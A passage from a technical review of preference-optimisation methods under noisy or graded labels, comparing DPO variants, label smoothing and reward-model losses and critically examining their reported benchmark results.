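In the main noise test, Qwen2.5 1.5B was trained on UltraFeedback, and its answers were compared with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. The other methods include γ-PO, Sun and colleagues' dynamic-margin method. Dr.DPO guards against shifts in the whole data distribution, and RE-PO can reverse labels but has no state for ties.

| Method | 0% flips | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
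|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |
| ROPO | 58.8 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| RE-PO | 61.3 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| Dr.DPO | 53.1 | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| γ-PO | 52.5 | 51.9 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| "rDPO" | 54.4 | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |

PLC-DPO and ROPO stayed above 50% even with 30% of labels flipped, while the other four methods fell far below 50%. That difference is too large to be chance. The 5-point gap between PLC-DPO and ROPO at 30% flips is less certain, because these figures come from Vicuna, which has only 80 prompts, so 5 points is four prompts. Vicuna was also PLC-DPO's best benchmark on all three models in the main comparison, which had no added noise. Results on Vicuna also vary between runs. When Cho and colleagues trained on clean data with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the win rate was 7.0 points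 for PLC-DPO and 7.8 for plain DPO.

A second test used Qwen2.5 7B on two other datasets, Nectar and ORPO-mix, and compared each method against DPO trained on the same labels. Without flipped labels, PLC-DPO was about even with DPO, winning 50.0% of comparisons on Nectar and 50.9% on ORPO-mix. With 30% of labels flipped, it won 72.3% and 69.5%, while ROPO won 69.3% and 68.7%. Without flips, ROPO won only 25.9% on Nectar, perhaps because filtering out a fifth of a fairly clean dataset hurt more than it helped. These results suggest that PLC-DPO's main advantage over ROPO is that it does less damage when the labels are already good.

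The row marked "rDPO" should not count for or against robust DPO, because it is unclear which method the researchers ran. The paper's experimental setup cites a 2024 paper on separating length from quality in DPO, while its related work section cites Ray Chowdhury and colleagues for the correction for random flips. The list of baseline settings doesn't resolve the ambiguity. If the researchers ran the length correction, which isn't designed to handle flipped labels, that would explain why the results in this row fall fastest.

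Uniform smoothing appears only in the main comparison, which uses UltraFeedback without added noise and covers three models and seven benchmarks. It scored lower than plain DPO in 18 of the 21 model-benchmark pairs, which agrees with the Mistral results in *ROPO*. This matters because smoothing is the easiest way to soften a label. The results do not show how smoothing would compare with DPO in these models once labels are flipped.

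### Planted ties and human disagreement

Cho and colleagues also replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs of equally rated answers, recorded in random order. PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% with 30% of pairs replaced. RE-PO, which must treat one answer in every tie as better, reached 51.6%.

Other results suggest that the tied state contributes little, even though this result appears to support it. On data without planted ties, removing the tied state lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6%. There is no such ablation on the data with planted ties. The tied weight is also only slightly higher for planted ties. A model trained on the original data gave them an average tied weight of 0.094, compared with 0.084 for other pairs. The flipped weight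 rose more, from 0.127 for other pairs to 0.194 for planted ties. PLC-DPO therefore seems to soften ties mostly by dividing weight between the clean and flipped states.

The check against human disagreement used 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, with no further training.

| Votes in MultiPref | Pairs | Average tied weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,413 | 0.081 |
| Divided | 4,774 | 0.090 |
| Tie the most common vote | 1,274 | 0.100 |

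The order is right, and with this many pairs the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are tiny. A pair that most raters call a tie gets only 0.02 more tied weight than a unanimous one, which is not enough to sort individual pairs. The tied weight also can't separate near-ties from divergent preferences, since both raise it slightly. The paper prints the difference between divided and unanimous pairs as −1.6%, but its own averages give +11%.

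### When a model corrects its own labels

PLC-DPO uses the model's margin to judge the labels, but the model learned its margins from those labels. Suppose the short answer is labeled the winner in 70 of 100 similar pairs. If the other 30 labels are random errors, the model learns to prefer short answers, and PLC-DPO correctly reverses the 30 labels that contradict this preference.

The same pattern could arise because most raters skimmed the long answers and missed that they were better. The model would still learn to prefer short answers and would reverse the 30 correct labels. Or perhaps 70% of people really prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones. In that case, no label is wrong, and the reversals remove the minority's preference from the data. Linear mixing with accurate soft labels would have settled at 0.7. The margins look the same in all three cases, so no rule based on margins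 alone can distinguish them.

In Cho and colleagues' experiments, the first 20% of training accounts for only 1.9% of all the correction, so early mistakes have little influence. With 20% of labels flipped, extending the plain DPO warm-up from 7% to 30% of training raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6% and hardly changed how well the flipped weight identified the planted flips. These results suggest that accidents early in training do little harm, but they don't address errors that plain DPO would also learn, because a longer warm-up gives the model more time to learn them.

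They also checked the flipped weight against outside information. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a truly flipped pair gets a higher flipped weight than an unflipped one, so random guessing scores 0.5. With 20% of labels flipped, the AUROC was 0.731. On clean held-out pairs, the flipped weight predicted disagreement between the dataset's label and a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, with an AUROC of 0.779.

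However, Skywork-Reward-V2 is also the judge in most of the paper's evaluations. A method that moves labels towards this reward model's preferences will score well in those evaluations whether or not the preferences are sound. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the 7B model's win rate on Vicuna was 61.3% instead of 76.9%. On 200 prompts from AlpacaEval 2, it was 56.8%, and the lead over ROPO was a quarter of a point. The improvement over DPO is therefore real, but probably smaller than the evaluations with Skywork-Reward-V2 suggest.

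The most worrying result is in an appendix, from a test where the planted errors fell on what the paper calls hard pairs. The AUROC was 0.29 with 5% of labels corrupted, 0.37 with 10%, 0.49 with 20% and 0.59 with 30%. At the lowest rate, the planted flips had an average flipped weight of 0.07 and the other pairs 0.28, so PLC-DPO treated the planted flips as less likely to be wrong than the other labels. The main text mentions only that the AUROC rises with more corruption. The result makes sense if hard pairs are those that the model tends to rank wrongly, because flipping such a label makes it match the model's ranking.

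In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) look for a signal other than the raw margin. They start from the idea that weighting labels can undo the effect of flips. If 90% of people prefer the first answer and 30% of labels are flipped, only 66% of labels favour it. Giving those labels 4.6 times the weight of the others restores the optimum to 90%. A small network learns the weights from the sum and the difference of the two answers' implicit rewards.

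Earlier methods of this kind usually needed a small set of trusted labels to train such a network. Qu and colleagues instead translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and train the network so that the model's preference stays the same. They report improvements over several DPO variants on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's conversations, mostly at medium and high rates of random label flips. This consistency test suits random errors, because a model is unlikely to reproduce them after a paraphrase. But a model that always prefers the longer answer will also pass, because translating the prompt doesn't change the answers' lengths.

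### Soft labels that may be wrong

The methods so far start from binary labels. DPO-PRO starts from a soft label p and assumes that p itself may be off. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, let an imagined opponent move p by up to

s = √(ρ p(1 − p))

in whichever direction raises the loss, which is always against the model's current preference. The constant ρ sets how far the opponent can go. The DPO losses for the two orders differ by exactly h, so moving p by s adds s|h| to the linear-mixing loss. DPO-PRO is thus linear mixing with a penalty on the size of the margin, and the penalty is largest where p is near 0.5.

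For p above 0.5, the target therefore falls from p to p − s. If p − s is below 0.5, the optimal margin is exactly zero.

| Soft label p | Linear mixing | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.34 | 2.00 |
| 1 | none | none | none |

With ρ = 0.1, any label between 0.35 and 0.65 has a best margin of zero. At p = 1, s is zero, so the penalty vanishes and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. A label of exactly 1 often comes from a single rater, so the method gives no protection when p is least certain. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing binary labels first. With e = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, every target becomes 0.805, which gives the same optimum as plain smoothing at a rate of 0.195.

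In their noise test on UltraFeedback, the researchers took p from a reward model and replaced it with p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α, using α = 0.3 and α = 0.6. For α below one half, this pulls every label towards 0.5. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini preferred the trained Phi-3-mini model's answer to the dataset's chosen one.

| Method | No noise | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
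| Dr.DPO | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

DPO-PRO led only at α = 0.6, where the labels favour the wrong answer. At that setting all labels lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so with ρ = 0.1 the best margin for every pair is zero. The method resists reversed labels by learning almost nothing from them, which is appropriate but only a modest achievement. The workshop paper also reports that DPO-PRO was best at every noise level when a reward model did the scoring, but its table shows both baselines ahead at α = 0.3. The later conference version corrects this.

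### A public-health test

The same team designed DPO-PRO for a real problem at ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that gives new and expectant mothers health advice by phone but can make only a limited number of live calls each week. In the team's simulation, 2,100 mothers share 210 calls. A health worker writes an instruction such as "prefer both young and elderly beneficiaries", and a language model turns it into a reward function, a formula that determines who gets called.

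A rater cannot judge such a formula just by reading it, because its quality depends on who receives calls. Kim and colleagues therefore simulated the calls for each formula, showed GPT-4o mini the outcomes for 9,500 pairs, and used the model's ten judgments on each pair as the soft label.

In the first version of the test, with Llama 3 8B, DPO's win rate fell from 55.0% to 45.0% when the researchers added noise at α = 0.3, while DPO-PRO's rose from 35.3% to 63.9%. Noise should not improve a method by 29 points, so this result probably reflects the test's instability more than robustness to noise.

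The second version used Phi-3-mini and added a better measure, the reward under human-designed formulas. DPO scored 5,465 without noise and 5,707 with it. All four versions of DPO-PRO beat DPO in both conditions, scoring 5,531 to 5,797 without noise and 5,791 to 5,905 with it. Win rates were mixed. With ρ = 0.3, DPO-PRO had a win rate of 15.7% without noise and 17.8% with it, compared with 15.4% and 13.8% for DPO.

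Noise again improved most of the scores. Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge's labels were already poor and that extra noise kept the models from fitting them too closely. If so, a model that had learned less from the labels might have done just as well. A comparison with the model from before preference training would have tested this.

### Soft labels or the reference model?

Many robust methods change the labels and the loss together, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. *ADPO* (Wang, 2025) separately varied whether the labels were soft or hard and whether there was a reference model. The experiments used artificial preferences and no text. Small networks with 8,000 to 260,000 parameters learned to pick the best of four items under four kinds of noise, each at three strengths. The score is the average probability that the network gives to the best item, so guessing scores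 0.25.

| Average over 12 conditions | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Without a reference model | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| With a reference model | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The reference model made about ten times as much difference as the type of label. With a reference model, hard labels did better in eight of the twelve conditions. The condition closest to planted flips showed no clear pattern, since hard labels did better with 5% and 20% of labels flipped, and soft labels did better with 10%.

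The large effect shows the value of starting from a good model rather than the value of a new loss, for two reasons. First, Wang calls the version without a reference model "standard DPO", but DPO includes a reference model, and the version with hard labels and a reference model has exactly the DPO loss. Second, the reference model had trained on clean data for 30 steps, which gave it correct information that the other networks never had.

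The result on labels is more useful because it contradicts the common belief that soft labels protect against noise. In these experiments, the soft labels came from the noisy rewards. An extreme error in a reward produces a label close to 0 or 1, so the worst errors get the most confident labels. Soft labels from a divided panel of raters would not have this flaw, and Wang expects them to do better.

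### Errors on close pairs

Experimenters usually flip labels on obvious and doubtful pairs equally often. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) used more realistic noise. A reward model with 70 billion parameters scored the answers in 300,000 pairs. In the noiseless version, the higher-scoring answer always won. In the noisy version, each winner was drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry probability, which makes flips more likely when the scores are close, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless version.

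They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on increasing amounts of these labels, and used each model to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers to a prompt. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation with noiseless labels and 95.1% when noise had changed a third of the labels. The curve therefore kept its shape, but the noise may still have lowered the reward. The study covers only reward models, not DPO.

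Bradley-Terry sampling changes a third of the labels, but these changes are much milder than random flips. Most of them fall on pairs that were nearly even, and a pair that 95% of people would decide the same way keeps an expected vote share of 0.95. Flipping 33.6% of labels at random would lower that pair's expected share to 0.65. The percentage of "wrong" labels is therefore a poor guide to the harm unless one also knows which pairs they fall on.

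### How real errors differ from planted ones

Random flips are also easier to find than real errors. Many real errors probably fall on pairs of responses that are close in quality, where it is rarely possible to tell from a single label whether it is wrong. A method that catches planted flips may therefore not catch real errors as well.

A bigger difference between planted and real errors is that real errors can share a cause. Cho and colleagues themselves list length and confident wording among the cues that distort labels. Imagine 100 pairs in which the longer answer deserves to win half the time. If 20 labels are flipped at random, the longer answer still wins about 50 pairs, so the model doesn't learn a preference about length from the errors. If raters instead wrongly pick the longer answer in 20 of the 50 pairs where the shorter one is better, the longer answer wins 70. The error rate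 is still 20%, but the model now learns to prefer long answers, and the 30 correct labels that favor the shorter answer start to look like errors. A judge that favors long answers would then score the result as an improvement. Xu and colleagues did plant errors that depend on length, but their method had length as a feature.

These experiments also add errors to datasets that already contain some. Skywork-Reward-V2's preferences differed from 22.9% of UltraFeedback's labels. If 20% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels makes 32% wrong, because a fifth of the flips correct an existing error. The "0%" column in these tables therefore still includes noise, and a method that does well there may be correcting real errors or may just produce responses the judge prefers.

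Added ties have a similar problem, since raters often prefer one of two answers with equal scores, as they did in HelpSteer2. Swapping labels also cannot create a divergent preference, in which two groups of people want different answers, because such a preference has no single correct label to restore.

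## Training comparisons on ordinary preference data

On preference data without planted errors, the two papers that test graded labels most directly report opposite results. Both train with linear mixing and a soft preference label for each pair. This did far worse than DPO with binary labels in one paper and better in the other.

### Linear mixing on everyday plans

The unfavourable result is from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, which fine-tuned PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. The larger PaLM 2-L supplied the soft labels, and DPO received the same labels rounded to a single winner per pair. The planning dataset, Plasma Plan, has about 60,000 training pairs. Each pairs a human-written plan for an everyday goal, such as seeing a film, with one by PaLM 2-L. A "skewed" version leaves out pairs with labels of 0.8 and above, and a "stairs" version has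 fewer confident labels than doubtful ones. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which PaLM 2-L preferred the trained model's answer to one by GPT-4.

| Training data | Starting model | DPO | Linear mixing | Geometric weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma Plan | 24.5 | 66.2 | 35.7 | 72.4 |
| Plasma Plan, skewed | 24.5 | 67.6 | 44.6 | 72.4 |
| Plasma Plan, stairs | 24.5 | 65.9 | 46.2 | 68.9 |
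| Anthropic, helpful | 5.7 | 16.2 | 16.1 | 19.8 |
| Anthropic, harmless | 31.5 | 41.0 | 39.5 | 43.3 |
| Reddit summaries | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

On Plasma Plan, linear mixing improved results about a quarter as much as DPO did. On the last three datasets, it scored within 1.5 points of DPO. Geometric weighting beat DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 to 6.2 points.

The 30-point gap on Plasma Plan is much smaller on the paper's other measure, the average probability the judge gave each method's plans. That average was 54.3% for DPO, 45.5% for linear mixing and 55.9% for geometric weighting. A plan counts as a win whenever its probability is at least 0.5, so the judge must have found many of the plans close to GPT-4's, and a modest shift in quality moved many of them across that threshold.

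The results also depend on the opponent. When the skewed labels replaced the full set, linear mixing's win rate against GPT-4 rose by 9 points, but its win rate against PaLM 2-L's plans fell by 7, from 76.0% to 68.6%. Each setting had only one training run, so it is hard to tell whether either change is more than chance. The ranking of the three losses is more dependable, because it was the same on all three planning sets with both Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, two of Google's open models. With Gemma 7B on the full set, the win rates against PaLM 2-L were 82.6% for geometric weighting, 79.6% for DPO and 74.3% for linear mixing.

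Length may explain part of the ranking, because AI judges often favour longer answers and neither of the paper's measures corrects for length. The paper prints two example plans for each method. The plans from linear mixing have 3 and 6 steps, those from DPO have 6 and 8, and those from geometric weighting have 7 and 11, though two examples per method are weak evidence.

The Reddit and Anthropic rows come from the rebuilt datasets. An appendix reports training on the original pairs, where most of PaLM 2-L's labels were above 0.95 or below 0.55. On these pairs, linear mixing beat DPO in five of nine comparisons, and the two were never more than 2.8 points apart. Linear mixing also beat DPO by 1.2 points on helpfulness and 2.1 on harmlessness when the researchers trained one model on the helpful and harmless data together.

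The paper concludes that training on more varied soft labels produces better models. The evidence for this is weak, because rebuilding the datasets changed the answers as well as the labels. On the harmless data, DPO's win rate against GPT-4 was 32.7% with the original pairs and 41.0% with the rebuilt ones, even though DPO used only binary labels both times. On Reddit summaries, its win rate fell from 6.7% to 4.0%.

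### Graded targets from ratings and Reddit votes

In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim and colleagues derived each soft label from the gap between the quality scores of the two answers. One training set was UltraFeedback, whose answers GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. The other was a sample of about 55,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, where an answer's score is its Reddit upvotes minus its downvotes. GPT-4 then scored the trained models' MT-Bench answers out of 10.

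| Model and training data | Before preference training | DPO | Graded targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, GPT-4 ratings | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, GPT-4 ratings | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 ratings | – | 7.41 | 7.58 |
| Gemma 2B, Reddit votes | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, Reddit votes | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

Training on Reddit votes with DPO made the 7B model worse than it had been before preference training, while training with graded targets improved it. The 0.74-point difference is large for MT-Bench. Repeated runs in Yao and colleagues' KTO experiments had standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.11, so the differences after training on GPT-4's ratings (0.01 to 0.17) could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues also report each method's highest-scoring checkpoint on MT-Bench, which inflates all the scores and favors methods whose scores fluctuate more.

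They tested the same models on RewardBench, using the DPO margin to pick the better of two answers. Graded targets raised the average from 59.4 to 62.3 for the 2B model and from 73.0 to 75.6 for the 7B model. Most of the 7B model's gain came from reasoning questions and older preference datasets, but its score on safety questions fell from 73.7 to 71.1.

### Why the two papers disagree

The source of the labels probably matters most. In the planning experiments, PaLM 2-L both labelled the pairs and judged the results, so a rounded label was the verdict the judge would have given. By the judge's standards, DPO was training on error-free labels, and fitting them closely could do little harm. Reddit votes predict GPT-4's preferences much less reliably. Kim and colleagues give the example of a pair with 142 and 140 votes, which a binary label treats as a clear win.

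Kim and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. Graded targets beat DPO by 0.44 and 0.74 points on Reddit votes, but by only 0.01 and 0.13 for the same models on ratings by GPT-4, which was also the judge. A further experiment in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* also fits it. When the model labelled its own new plans during training, rounding those labels for DPO made the model worse, while geometric weighting improved it.

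The spread of the labels also differs. Kim and colleagues drew equal numbers of Reddit pairs from four bands of vote gaps. With the scaling constant they used for the 7B model, a gap of 2 votes gives a target of 0.65, a gap of 7 gives 0.89 and a gap of 27 gives 0.9997. About half the pairs therefore had targets of 0.89 or more and trained the model much as binary labels would, while only the close pairs limited the margin. In the planning data, many labels lay between 0.7 and 0.9, so linear mixing limited the margin on most pairs, including those where the judge's verdict never changed. The near-equal results on the original Reddit and Anthropic pairs, whose labels are mostly at the two ends of the range, support this explanation.

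The third difference is β, which sets how far the model can move for a given target. In the planning experiments, β was 0.1, so linear mixing with a label of 0.8 reaches its optimum when the two log-ratios differ by 14. Kim and colleagues used a β of 0.01. For their 7B model on UltraFeedback, a one-point gap in ratings gives a target of 0.75, but the optimum is at a difference of 110. They also tuned the scaling constant, and therefore the sharpness of the targets, on validation accuracy, while the planning experiments used the judge's probabilities unchanged.

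This makes the two results compatible. Linear mixing can fall well behind when the labels are moderate, β is large and the judge agrees with every rounded label. Neither paper tested linear mixing at several values of β, so how much each factor contributes is unknown. Training on Plasma Plan with β = 0.01 and scoring the plans with an unrelated judge would be informative.

### Uniform and adaptive smoothing

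Label smoothing with one fixed rate has a poorer record than labels tailored to each pair. When Kim and colleagues smoothed UltraFeedback's labels at e = 0.1 and e = 0.2, the 7B model scored 7.12 at both rates, compared with 7.40 for plain DPO. Cho and colleagues also found uniform smoothing worse than DPO in most of their comparisons.

Sun and colleagues, whose "rDPO" baseline is uniform smoothing, are the main exception. They had each starting model write five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, then paired the answers that the reward model ArmoRM scored highest and lowest. The table compares the results with those of their own method, γ-DPO. Each cell gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled to correct for the judge's preference for long answers, followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from chatbot users.

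| Starting model | DPO | Uniform smoothing | γ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.8 / 32.7 | 47.8 / 34.4 | 47.8 / 35.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.5 / 17.1 | 23.7 / 17.5 | 23.8 / 17.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.8 / 60.3 | 68.2 / 59.1 | 70.6 / 64.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.3 / 54.3 | 34.1 / 65.2 | 34.4 / 68.4 |

Most of the gains from smoothing are small compared with the standard errors, which are 1.2 to 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2. For Mistral on Arena-Hard, another table in the paper lists smoothing at 16.3 instead of 17.5, which would put it below DPO. The 11-point gain for Qwen on Arena-Hard is too large to be judging noise, but two other variants also beat DPO there by 5 to 7 points, which suggests the DPO run was unusually weak.

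γ-DPO itself uses no graded labels. It subtracts a target γ from the margin inside the DPO loss, and sets a higher γ for pairs on which the model's own reward gap is already large. A higher γ increases a pair's gradient weight, so training concentrates on clear pairs and eases off on doubtful ones. This costs less than 1% of extra training time. Sun and colleagues describe it as an approximate form of adaptive smoothing, but the loss still falls with every increase in the margin, so it has no finite optimum.

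Huang and colleagues tested their confidence-aware smoothing against DPO with a fixed smoothing rate. They trained Zephyr 7B and StarChat2 15B on the UltraFeedback and Orca datasets for one and two epochs. The adaptive version did better for both models when judged by GPT-4 and by ArmoRM, and for Zephyr this held at three starting rates, including no smoothing. They published the results only as bar charts. ArmoRM is also not an independent check, because they used its prediction of UltraFeedback's overall score and had trained the models on UltraFeedback labels.

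### Preference strength in reward models

Reward models have used graded judgements for longer than DPO has, but usually without lowering the target probability. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) asked raters how much better the chosen answer was, in four steps from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". It then subtracted a margin m, larger for stronger preferences, from the reward difference Δ inside the usual loss:

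−log σ(Δ − m)

The loss now stays high until Δ is well above m. In Meta's comparison, the margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear winner but also pushed the scores towards two extremes. A larger margin strengthened both effects. This loss has no finite optimum, unlike linear mixing with a soft label.

A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) dropped the margin because it helped less as the dataset grew. With enough comparisons, a model can learn from wins and losses alone that one kind of answer is much better than another, so the raters' grades add less. Meta still removed pairs with similar answers before training. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) tried several losses designed to widen the gap between rewards but defined its reward model's loss with the standard Bradley-Terry formula.

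*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) compared margins with soft labels. Ordinary training overfitted on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, with training loss falling fast while validation loss rose. Adding a margin to those pairs barely helped, since the rewards within each pair already differed widely. Soft labels helped more, and combining the two worked best. Adding a margin to the whole dataset also improved the model.

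The most careful comparison is in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 6,766 human comparisons. They tested the ordinary loss, Llama 2's margin loss and a new "scaled" loss, −m log σ(Δ), where m is 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". Scaling has the same effect as repeating each comparison m times in the data.

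The two graded losses weight strong preferences differently. When two rewards are equal, the margin loss gives a strong preference 1.3 times the gradient weight of a slight one, and the scaled loss gives it three times as much. When the reward difference reaches 3, the ratio is 4.2 for the margin loss and still three for the scaled loss. The margin loss therefore continues to widen the reward difference on strong pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

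| Loss | RewardBench, from scratch | RewardBench, after training on ratings | DPO version: AlpacaEval 2 | DPO version: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

The scaled loss beat the ordinary one by about one point from both starting points, so strength seems to carry some useful information. When training from scratch, the gain came from safety questions and difficult chat pairs, while accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 97.9 to 96.0. Kaufmann and colleagues' result for stated strength on MultiPref was inconclusive, which is a reason for caution.

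Almost none of this carried over to the language model when it was trained with DPO. The three DPO versions were within 0.7 points of one another on AlpacaEval 2, where the standard error is about 1.7, and within 0.3 points on Arena-Hard, where the 95% intervals extend almost 3 points either way. Wang and colleagues read the scaled version's slight lead as evidence for modelling strength, but the differences are too small to rank the versions. On Arena-Hard, all three also scored below the starting model's 55.7, while reinforcement learning with the best reward model reached 85.0, so the training method mattered far more than the loss.

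In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang and colleagues kept the scaled loss for their reward models, citing the earlier comparison. But according to the 2025 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a different work from the statistical review of the same name), the most common approach is to reduce graded ratings to a winner and a loser, and using preference strength has not become standard.

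Kim and colleagues used soft targets for reward models. RewardBench scores rose from 63.6 to 65.7 for the 2B model and from 73.3 to 74.6 for the 7B model. When the 2B reward model picked the best of 256 answers, the MT-Bench score was 5.28 with soft targets and 5.16 with binary ones. With 16 or 64 answers, binary targets did slightly better. This suggests that soft targets mainly protect against answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly, since a larger pool is more likely to contain them.

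### Softening unclear pairs or leaving them out

The simplest alternative to a soft label is to delete the unclear pair. HelpSteer2's developers did this when votes were split, and Yao and colleagues' gate did it when a single answer was doubtful. Of the studies covered here, only Kim and colleagues' directly compares deleting with softening. They trained the 7B model with ordinary DPO on only the pairs whose score gap exceeded a threshold.

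| Training data | Share of pairs kept | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 ratings, DPO on all pairs | 100% | 7.40 |
| Gap above 0 | 94% | 6.93 |
| Gap above 1 | 58% | 7.03 |
| Gap above 2 | 35% | 7.07 |
| Graded targets on all pairs | 100% | 7.53 |
| Reddit votes, DPO on all pairs | 100% | 6.49 |
| Gap above 1 | 83% | 6.76 |
| Gap above 2 | 74% | 7.04 |
| Gap above 5 | 57% | 7.08 |
| Graded targets on all pairs | 100% | 7.23 |

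On Reddit votes, dropping the closest 43% of pairs produced four-fifths of the improvement from graded targets. Most of the benefit therefore came from not training at full strength on close votes, and the remaining 0.15 points may be due to chance. Geometric weighting works on a similar principle.

On GPT-4's ratings, every filter made the model worse. Removing the 6% of pairs with equal scores lowered the model's result by 0.47 points, while removing another 36% raised it slightly. The first drop is suspiciously large, because the winner of a pair with equal scores is essentially arbitrary. Variation between runs or the choice of checkpoint is a more likely cause. If such variation is that large, the 0.13-point lead of graded targets over DPO on this dataset is very weak evidence that graded targets work better.

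A third option is to train on unclear pairs with a different method. *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO learned less effectively from pairs with a small reward difference, so it separated them from the easy pairs and used reinforcement learning with a better reference model. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler method, MixDPO. It sorts UltraFeedback's pairs by the gap between their ratings, trains with DPO from the clearest pairs to the less clear, and then uses the pairs with a gap below 0.5 for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model only learns to imitate the winning answer.

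MixDPO switches losses because DPO can lower the probability of both answers, a problem that soft labels do not prevent. Pang and colleagues associate it with pairs whose answers are similar. Imitation raises the winner's probability directly, so if the necklace pair were a near-tie, the model would learn the recorded winner without learning to avoid the other answer. Imitation is appropriate only if the winner is good, however, and two equally bad answers also have a small gap.

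Pang and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 pairs, sorted by gap. Sets with clearer pairs gave better results. This shows that a close pair is less useful for training than a clear one, but not that adding close pairs to a larger dataset does harm. The main comparison includes SelectiveDPO, a 2025 method by Gao and colleagues that removes pairs with a high DPO loss on validation. GPT-4.1 was the judge.

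| Method, Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.7 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 4.82 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 5.82 |
| MixDPO, gap below 0.5 | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 | 6.17 |
| MixDPO, gap below 1 | 6.5 | 25.5 | – | – |
| MixDPO, gap below 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | – | – |

MixDPO won clearly on AlpacaEval 2 but lost to DPO on Arena-Hard, although the paper describes its gains as consistent. With Mistral 7B, it matched or beat DPO on every measure. Removing difficult pairs with SelectiveDPO nearly doubled the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 but barely changed the other results, probably because the answers got longer.

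The results depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 increases the number of pairs sent to supervised training from about 7,400 to about 30,700, and the model ends up with a lower raw win rate than it had before preference training. Pairs with a gap of about one point may still contain useful preference information that supervised training does not use. A long supervised stage at the end may also overwrite what the model learned from DPO. Training the stages in the other order would help distinguish these explanations.

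Other details make it hard to judge how much MixDPO adds to filtering. One ablation stops after the DPO stage and discards the difficult pairs. Pang and colleagues say that adding the supervised stage notably improved the length-controlled win rate "without substantially compromising" the raw one. Many baselines were models released by other researchers, so their training may have differed in other ways. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3, SelectiveDPO scored 3.3% compared with 19.5% for DPO, which looks more like a failed run than a fair test of removing pairs. None of the experiments gave the unclear pairs soft labels, so they don't test whether MixDPO works better than softening.

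### Evidence on stability

Claims that graded labels make training "more stable" can refer to several different measurements, and the evidence for each is uneven.

The growth of the margin is the best documented. Kim and colleagues tracked it on UltraFeedback's validation pairs over three epochs (passes through the data). For the first two epochs, DPO's margins were only slightly larger than those with graded targets. In the third, DPO's margin rose sharply and its MT-Bench score fell, while with graded targets the margin stayed moderate and the score improved. Graded targets did worse than DPO at the end of the first epoch, which Kim and colleagues attributed to underfitting, so graded targets may need longer training.

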